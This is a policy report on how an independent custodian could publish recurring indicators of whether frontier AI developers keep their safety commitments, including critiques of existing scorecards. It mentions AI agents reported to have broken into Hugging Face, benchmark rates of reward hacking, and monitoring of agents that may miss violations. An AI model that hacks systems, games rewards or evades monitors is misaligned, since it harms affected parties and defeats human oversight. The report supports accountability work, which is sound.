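# Independently published metrics for verifying AI developers' compliance with safety commitments

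## What AI developers have promised and how the public learns whether they comply

A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to take or avoid some action for the sake of safety. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, monitor their behavior in use, and, more recently, give outside evaluators access. Some legislatures have begun to write parts of these promises into law. It is still hard for outsiders to check whether a company keeps its promises, because the company itself supplies most of the evidence.

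Official statistics offer one model for closing that gap. A national statistical office collects confidential data from firms, computes figures such as employment or output under fixed definitions, and publishes them on dates announced in advance. An independent body could do something similar for AI safety, for example by publishing the share of a company's AI activity that its monitoring systems covered in a given quarter. How far this could work depends first on what the companies promised, and outsiders could check some promises much more fully than others.

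### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight promises at the Biden White House, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

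The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the companies' promises. They promise to do internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or failures) before major releases, covering weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promise to limit access to unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to staff whose jobs require it. Other promises are to reward outsiders who report weaknesses and to publish a report on each significant new model that includes the safety evaluations they ran. Finally, the companies promise to share information with governments and one another, mark AI-generated audio and images, research societal risks, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

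Outsiders can see whether a company published its report, but not who has access to its model weights. Promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, and a company needs to disclose its dangerous-capability tests only to the extent that doing so is responsible.

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati ones, went further by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets out the thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, how the company will keep risks below them, and what it will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme case, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. Under a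 closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The seventh paragraph matters most for verification. In it, the signatories promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase the risks or reveal "sensitive commercial information" to an extent that the benefit to society does not justify. This exemption is wide, and in practice each company decides whether it applies. The signatories also promise to share the more detailed information with "trusted actors", including home governments or an "appointed body", which arguably leaves room for an independent organization to collect confidential data.

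Companies make their more specific promises in frameworks they write themselves. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research by AI. In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed it (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 5 November that the company planned to report within weeks on where it stood against the policy (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic wrote the threshold and holds most of the data needed to apply it.

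On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. Anthropic also committed that month to using embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a period with access to internal material. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month.

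Then, on 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some outlets call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities"; Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives both names for the same document. The conservative outlet behind The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

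- Internal controls will monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
- An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
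- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no enforcement mechanism; "morally binding" is Trump's phrase. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Under the wording quoted by The Western Journal, the auditors report to the board committee and no one is required to publish anything, so a company could comply with the whole accord without the public learning anything from it.

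Some terms are not public, so outside bodies cannot measure compliance with them. In early August 2026 the White House convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle how the government would treat frontier models. The White House kept the rulebook private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

### What the law already requires

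California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish and maintain a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts further duties on those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year.

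National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sets out those duties as they stood in late November. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a framework, follow it, and send the state a summary, usually each quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework, so commitments a company wrote voluntarily can become enforceable.

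Little of this has to reach the public. A developer can meet the transparency requirement by including the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, according to a law firm's article, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It may also make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes. The quarterly summaries go to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an article on a small news site.

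Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The House bill closest to one, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision at the end of November. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, wants stricter state laws to remain in force under it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

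### Where the evidence comes from now

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests the developer ran, what the model could do and what safeguards are in place. The developer chooses the tests and decides how to describe the results. Because the card is published when a model is released, it provides little information about what the company does between releases or with models it keeps for its own use. Some companies also issue risk reports, in which they argue at greater length that the danger from their models remains acceptable. These reports can cover internal use, but they still present the company's own assessment.

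One-off evaluations by outsiders can go deeper. METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, drew on interviews with employees and on internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to models and credits for running them.

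Anthropic redacted a good part of the report. McCandlish argued that the full details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. METR did the review at Anthropic's invitation, and nothing about the review commits Anthropic to invite it again on the same terms.

An audit examines a company's records and practices at one time and ends in an opinion. Its value depends heavily on who hires the auditor and who reads the opinion, and under the accord the readers may be a few directors. In a scorecard, outside reviewers rate several companies, working mostly from public documents and questionnaires. This makes the companies easy to compare, but the reviewers can seldom see more than the companies have chosen to disclose.

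The press has provided some of the plainest evidence of broken promises. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that staff concerns about security at OpenAI had gone unheeded for months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Duball notes that the newspaper had seen company emails. Leaks are valuable because no company selected them for release, but they come at random, so a year with few leaks is very weak evidence that developers kept their commitments.

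### Indicators, series and custodians

Readers can rarely tell from these sources whether a company is keeping a particular promise better or worse than it did three months ago. That comparison requires someone to measure the same thing repeatedly. An indicator is a quantity with a stated numerator, denominator and period that serves as evidence of whether a company meets a commitment. A series is the set of values produced by publishing an indicator repeatedly under a fixed definition, so that readers can compare them over time. The custodian is the body that collects the data and computes and publishes the indicator, and the companies it measures do not control it.

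For example, a developer that runs many thousands of AI agents on its own research might promise to monitor them. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own.

In its system card, the developer might explain that a second model reads the agents' actions and flags suspicious ones, and that this monitor caught nine in ten staged violations in a test. That result is evidence of how well the monitor detects violations, but not of how much of the agents' work it checks. An auditor could inspect the logs and procedures in March and conclude that, with some exceptions, the company monitored its agents as it had described. The audit is better evidence because the auditor looked at practice, but the opinion covers only the period and systems examined, and next year's auditor may examine others.

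For a quarterly series, the custodian would define the indicator in advance, for example as the percentage of all agent work hours that were monitored. If the developer monitored 38 million of 40 million hours in one quarter and 45 million of 60 million in the next, the indicator would fall from 95% to 75%. The developer could truthfully write in a system card that it was monitoring more hours than before, even though a larger share of its agents' work was unmonitored. Readers of the series could see the decline because the indicator accounts for total hours and is defined the same way each quarter.

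The series would depend on hours taken from the company's own logs, and a high share of monitored hours would mean little if the monitor misses much of what it should detect. An auditor can test the logs and a system card can report the monitor's detection rate, so the series would probably work best alongside audits and system cards.

Two published estimates on the same subject are not enough to establish a trend. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, put the speedup of the company's research at 1.5 times or more. About six weeks later, METR estimated it at roughly two times. Different people produced these estimates from different evidence, so the difference between them does not measure growth over those six weeks.

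Nothing described so far is a regular series of compliance figures based on non-public company data, but two arrangements have some of the necessary parts. New York's summaries will be quarterly. Current guidance gives companies 30 days after the end of each quarter to file, and the first full quarter under the Act ends in March 2027. But each company will be summarising its own assessments for a regulator, and someone would still have to define a common figure, compute it and publish it. METR had internal data and published a figure, but only once. Neither case rules out a series elsewhere, and a state office that receives incident reports could start a modest one by regularly publishing counts of them.

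## Turning a promise into an indicator, and what existing scorecards measure

The White House and Seoul promises contain no numerators, denominators or pass marks. Anyone checking compliance has to add them, and a company and its critics can reasonably disagree about each one. Three published scorecards already include such choices for most of the large developers.

### From wording to verdict

Judging whether a developer has kept a promise takes five steps. The 2023 promise to restrict access to unreleased model weights can serve as an example.

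1. **Wording.** The text says that access should depend on the needs of the job. It does not say who decides what a job needs.
2. **Action.** To keep the promise, a company has to decide which jobs need the weights, give access to the people in those jobs, and withdraw it when they move on.
3. **Trace.** These acts leave permission records and logs inside the company. They may also leave a paragraph in a public security document.
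4. **Quantity.** A custodian could define the indicator as the share of accounts able to read the weights on the last day of the quarter for which the company held a current written justification.
5. **Rule.** Someone must fix the values that count as compliance, preferably before seeing any data.

An indicator is valid to the extent that its value tracks what the promise was about, and it can lose validity at every step.

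A precisely worded commitment can still miss its purpose. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that required its nonprofit foundation to add, within a year, one director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, this met the minimum requirement but not the intent, because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. A yes/no indicator would correctly show that the duty was met but would reveal very little about the foundation's independence.

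At the second step, a company and a scorer may disagree about what a promise requires. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe two such disagreements. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond publication. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but got no credit because it had not stated that the scheme covered its AI systems.

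Outsiders lose the most information at the third step, because they see the security document but not the logs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how companies assess the cybersecurity risks that their models pose, but not how well they protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Those risk assessments are worth grading, but a company could test its models' hacking skills thoroughly and still protect the weights badly.

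The choice of quantity determines what the indicator leaves out. If the custodian counts only employees' accounts, the figure excludes contractors and AI agents with access. A yes/no indicator leaves out even more, because a company with justifications for 95% of its accounts and one with justifications for 40% can both answer yes.

Finally, suppose that 200 accounts can read the weights and the company has justifications for 188 of them, or 94%. The company passes if the threshold is 90% and fails if it is 95%. Read literally, the promise is broken by a single unjustified account, but the signatories almost certainly did not mean to count a few days' delay in updating access after someone changes jobs. The custodian would therefore do better to publish both the 94% and its rule, so that readers can apply a stricter one if they prefer. It also has to decide in advance how to treat a company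 that sends no figure.

### What an indicator counts

Resource indicators measure what a company commits to safety, such as the share of its computing power that goes to safety research. Procedure indicators measure how often it follows a given step, such as the share of new models that outsiders tested before release. Result indicators record what happened in the world or in a test, such as how often attackers got past a safeguard. Disclosure indicators record only whether the company published something.

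Disclosure is the easiest of these to measure, and also the easiest to mistake for the others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on, among many other things, whether they disclose how they divide computing power among the teams that build and release their main model. A company that disclosed giving its safety team almost no computing power could still earn the point. That is reasonable for a transparency index, but it is a mistake to cite the score as evidence of safe conduct.

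Outsiders can measure some results without the company's help. In early December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at a rate of 62.8%. However, neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a permitted rate, so a high rate breaks no promise in them. Outsiders also cannot test models that a company keeps for its own use. Gray Swan has a tie to OpenAI as well. The *OpenAI Report Card* indicates that its co-founder Zico Kolter and Christiano are the two directors who sit only on the OpenAI foundation's board. Gray Swan says that it funds its public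 evaluations independently and controls the findings, but a custodian would probably need to be more independent of the developers than that.

The right kind of indicator depends on the promise. Most of the 2023 promises are about procedures, such as testing models, restricting access and paying people who find flaws. A company can test a model diligently and still release one that is easy to attack, or skip the tests and happen to release one that is hard to attack. Figures on the procedure are therefore the direct evidence of compliance, while figures on results help readers see whether the procedure works.

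### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues examined whether companies had kept their commitments to the White House. They divided the text of the eight commitments into 30 excerpts, two to seven per commitment, and used each excerpt as a yes/no indicator. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined, so there were 480 scores to assign.

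The researchers used only material the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, model documentation and policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. After a manual search, they used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

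The two scorers agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but about half of the final scores were yes, so two people answering yes at random half the time would have agreed on about half the pairs. The scorers' rate is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement, even though the team had designed the questions to be decidable. The researchers attribute much of the initial disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

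The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

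The 17% score for model-weight security, reported in the abstract, stands out, with eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had met the indicator, so it doesn't establish that the company broke its promise. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting requires companies to publish what they do. A company could guard its weights very well and still score zero because it hadn't disclosed how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might have security reasons for not disclosing this, but reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that others could disclose more with little downside. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show how well the companies that scored zero protect their weights.

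A missing document is much stronger evidence of a breach when the company promised to publish it, as with the Seoul safety frameworks. Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, both signed at Seoul. The Future of Life Institute reported in its summer 2026 edition that neither had published a framework, two years after the summit. Unless the institute's search missed something, both companies have broken their promise.

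An awarded point can also mislead. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnership with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew this but had decided to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them, because the commitment gave them no basis for weighing one against the other.

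The 17% is uncertain, because the results section of the same paper gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed among the companies scoring zero in the text but is credited with all three indicators in the detailed tables. With Palantir at zero, the sixteen scores average 16.7%; with Palantir at 100%, they average 22.9%. Changing three of the 480 scores therefore moves the paper's most striking result by six points, but the overall mean by less than one. Readers can trace this because the researchers released every score with its justification. A statistical office would also issue a revision.

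Scores also depend on weighting. Each indicator counts equally in the overall score, so public reporting, with seven indicators, carries more than three times the weight of third-party reporting, with two. Weighting each commitment equally instead lowers the average from 53% to 49% for the same conduct.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. First, commitments should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. Second, they should fit the company. Several signatories develop few or no models of their own, so a promise to secure model weights made little sense for them. Third, commitments should provide for public verification, for instance by having each company report six months after signing on what it did about each commitment. If companies had followed the first and third recommendations in 2023, most of the zero scores would now be informative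 about compliance.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies much more on judgment. The summer 2026 edition of its index, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Five of the nine answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

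Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, though not every expert graded every domain. For each domain they covered, the experts gave each company a single grade and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28), Google DeepMind with a C (2.01) and Meta with a D+ (1.32). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, at 0.88 and 0.87. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. Grades varied widely across domains. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety.

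OpenAI's grade is a C in the table but a C+ in the text. The table is probably right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 on the usual American scale and OpenAI scored 0.02 points below that. It had received a C+ the previous winter.

The argument for this kind of grading is that experts can weigh a company's policy against its behavior. Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Meta would have scored the point on a yes/no indicator for having a policy. Experts can also respond to details that a rubric left out. For instance, the institute notes OpenAI's disclosure that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute also accepts news reports as evidence, so companies have less control over what the reviewers see.

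However, a reader cannot trace a grade back to the facts behind it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts agreed that a company deserved a C or gave it a mix of high and low grades. One expert was new to the panel in this edition, and a change of graders can shift a company's grade even if the company's practices stay the same. The final averaging also gives the four indicators on existential safety the same total weight as the ten on information sharing.

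A more basic problem for measuring compliance is that the index grades companies on many things they never promised. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Some reviewers criticized companies for relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a main safety strategy. It may be fair to mark a developer down for these things, but they are not broken commitments.

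Panel grades are therefore a poor way to check whether a company kept a particular promise this quarter, though they are sensible for judging how responsible it is overall. A custodian could have the same experts write the criteria and decide which evidence is good enough, then leave the counting to people who apply the criteria mechanically. Where judgment is unavoidable, the custodian could publish the spread of opinion along with the average.

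### When the yardstick changes between editions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has appeared three times, most recently in December 2025, and Wan and colleagues describe it as one of the few metrics tracked over time that were designed for AI companies. It consists of 100 yes/no indicators of what a company discloses: 34 about the resources used to build its main model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies, and the average was just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little reason to aim for a very good one.

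The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. These averages do not form a trend because the method changed with each edition, and much of the rise and fall may come from those changes. In 2023 the researchers scored companies on information that was already public. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and much of the improvement came from facts that companies disclosed for the first time in those reports. In 2025 the researchers substantially rewrote the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some companies, among them Anthropic and Mistral, did not prepare a report that year, so the researchers gathered the evidence themselves.

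Even so, some disclosure did get worse. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Comparing the same company on the same question in both years remains valid when the method changes. An average of all such comparisons would have measured any decline more reliably than the fall from 58 to 40.

Press reports of the score tend to omit this qualification. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) cited the fall from 58 to 40 as evidence that disclosure had declined overall. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) warned Brazilian readers to interpret the fall with care because the criteria had changed, though its headline still described transparency as plummeting.

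The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition of its scorecard, which makes the two editions easier to compare. But it also added two indicators in the domain of current harms, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. Because the indicators have no fixed weights, nobody can work out what the grades would have been without these two.

| | Evidence | Scoring and weights | Comparison over time |
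|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own publications only | 30 yes/no indicators with equal weight | One edition |
| Future of Life Institute | Publications, news reports, benchmarks, company survey | Experts grade six domains and choose their own weights within each | Most indicators kept; panel and companies change slightly |
| Wan and colleagues | Company reports, or the researchers' own search where a company sends none | 100 yes/no indicators, scored out of 100 | Evidence rules changed in 2024, indicators in 2025 |

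A custodian that based its figures on internal records would depend less on what companies choose to reveal, but it would still face the problems of definition, weighting and continuity. Some promises would be hard to score even with access to every record.

### Vague, conditional and rewritten promises

In 2023 the White House signatories said that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had either adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. This result reflects the scorers' definition at least as much as the companies' conduct. Requiring only that a department exist could have passed nearly every company, while requiring that it have the power to block a launch might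 have passed none.

A custodian could handle this by asking each signatory to state, before the first reporting period, what it thinks the promise requires, and then measuring the company against that statement. Companies would be tempted to choose something easy, but their choices would be public and comparable with their rivals'. If a company refused to provide a statement, the honest entry would be "not assessable" rather than zero, because a zero would hide the fact that the problem is the promise's wording.

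A conditional promise raises a different problem, because it can go years without requiring anything. A company that has never reached one of its thresholds has not broken the Seoul promise to hold back models that are too dangerous, but it has not shown that it would keep that promise either. Counting such cases as passes can raise a scorecard's averages, as it did for watermarking, the marking of AI-generated audio and images. That commitment averaged 92%, the highest of the eight commitments, because half the companies had no audio or image models and automatically received full marks. The eight companies that did have such models averaged 84%.

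A custodian therefore needs to record each conditional promise as kept, broken or not triggered, and only the first two should count towards a compliance rate. The rate then depends heavily on who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and at present the company usually does. The Future of Life Institute found that companies seldom express their thresholds as quantities, which makes it hard for anyone else to tell when a model has crossed one. Anthropic's threshold for the acceleration of its own research is a current example.

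Before a trigger is met, a custodian can still measure whether the company is watching for it. The custodian could publish the share of new models that the company tested against each threshold, how long before release it tested them, and whether the framework names someone with the authority to stop a deployment. Some promises are not yet specific enough to measure even in this way. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive each expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development, on condition that companies in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms. The institute points out that the proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

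In the third kind of case, a company rewrites a promise before it has to act on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 according to the company's page on the policy, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

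A serious argument for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone may do little more than give less careful companies the lead. But the institute's reviewers argue that if each developer may relax its standards because others have, standards across the industry will gradually fall. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges, and it urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

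Whoever is right, the change is hard to score. If a scorecard applies only the current text, it measures Anthropic's compliance with a weaker promise and leaves out the old one. If it applies the old text to conduct after February, it marks the company as breaking a pledge that it had openly withdrawn. The institute's index records the change in its commentary, but Anthropic's grade for its safety framework was still a B-, the best of the nine, and its overall grade was a C+, the same as the previous winter. The grades don't show how much the rewrite affected Anthropic's score, if at all.

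A custodian should archive every version of every commitment, with the dates it applied, and judge each decision against the version in force at the time. If a developer trained a model without the promised safeguards in January and weakened the promise in February, the January decision is still a breach, although the same decision in March would not be. The custodian should keep its own copies because companies often take down old documents or bury them deep in their websites, as Wang and colleagues found.

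An archive alone is not enough, because a company can raise its compliance rate by withdrawing promises. If it keeps nine of its ten promises, withdrawing the one it broke raises its rate from 90% to 100%. Next to the rate, the custodian should publish how many promises are in force and how many the company has added, tightened, loosened or withdrawn since the last release. Someone has to classify each change, and a wholesale rewrite such as version 3.0, which also built the policy around published roadmaps and risk reports, has to be compared with the previous version clause by clause.

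The wording of a commitment can differ between versions even when nobody intends to weaken it. The White House text of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, but the September text covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. If each company remained bound by the text it had signed, Inflection, which signed in July, could have improved on its last model without the promises applying to the new one, while Cohere, which signed in September, could not. Once New York's RAISE Act makes large developers' own frameworks enforceable, the state too will have to establish what a framework said on the date in question.

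## Figures that could show whether commitments are kept

When a developer tests, secures and monitors its models, its ordinary business systems record this work. Test logs are dated, access-management software lists who can open which files, and a computing cluster's scheduler records each job it starts. A custodian could compute most of the candidate indicators below from such records.

In the table, a run is a single task that a model carries out from start to finish. A run is tool-using if the model can execute commands, browse the web or otherwise act on other systems. Inference is the computing used to run a model after it has been trained. A qualifying model is one that the commitment covers.

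| Commitment | Numerator ÷ denominator | Frequency | Company record | A rise suggests (a fall, the opposite) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Qualifying models that passed through all required tests in time ÷ all qualifying models | Quarterly, with a 12-month total | Model registry, test logs | More punctual testing | The company may decide which models qualify |
| Testing | Business days of access for outside testers ÷ number of outside evaluations | Quarterly | Access logs | More time to find problems | Testers may get an early or restricted version |
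| Security | People able to reach model weights ÷ all staff and contractors | Quarterly, on the last day | Access-management system | Looser control | Leaves out AI agents and stolen logins |
| Security | Serious fixes past their deadline ÷ all serious fixes due | Quarterly | Vulnerability tracker | Slower repairs | The company sets severity and deadlines |
| Monitoring | Monitored tool-using runs ÷ all tool-using runs | Quarterly | Monitoring logs, job scheduler | Wider monitoring | The monitor may miss violations |
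| Monitoring | Changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviewed ÷ all such changes | Quarterly | Code-change history | More human review | A quick glance may count as a review |
| Incidents | Confirmed incidents, by severity ÷ million tool-using runs | Quarterly | Incident tracker | More incidents, or better detection | Leaves out undetected incidents |
| Incidents | Total days from discovery to disclosure ÷ incidents disclosed | Quarterly | Incident tracker, regulatory filings | Slower disclosure | Leaves out incidents still undisclosed |
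| Safety resources | Compute for safety work ÷ all research compute | Quarterly | Job scheduler, cost accounts | Higher priority for safety | The company decides what to call safety work |
| Safety resources | Safety researchers ÷ all researchers | Twice a year | Personnel records | Higher priority for safety | AI may replace researchers unevenly across teams |
| Pace | Compute needed for a fixed test score this year ÷ compute needed last year | Yearly | Training and test logs | Slower gains in efficiency | Does not reflect the best score attainable |
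| AI R&D automation | Inference for internal research ÷ all inference | Quarterly | Job scheduler | More use of AI in research | Customer demand also moves the figure |

### Testing

A test can finish before a model's release but after staff have started using the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April. An indicator tied to the announcement would count a test that finished on 6 April as on time, although staff had by then been able to use the model for almost six weeks. The custodian should therefore publish both the share of tests that finished before wide internal use and the share that finished before release.

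It also has to list the tests that count. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before deploying it widely inside the company. If the list contained only checks that fit into a day, a company could score 100% with very little testing.

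This indicator's denominator is weaker than its numerator. Under the EU rules, a developer must reassess a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk when its capabilities change materially, but the developer decides which changes are material, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). A company could improve a model in ten steps, call none material, and keep a perfect record on the few versions it did count. Delaney and colleagues share this concern, because internal models change through many short-lived variants that can add up to a much riskier system. A trigger the company does not control would help, such as a fixed amount of further training or a fixed number of staff with access.

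The numbers will also be small. If a developer deploys four qualifying models in a quarter, one late test lowers the share tested on time from 100% to 75%. Publishing "three of four" would be less misleading than a percentage, and a 12-month total would fluctuate less.

The time outside testers get is easier to establish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with Astra before release but that it received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio also reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organizations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to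 14 days' notice before a release.

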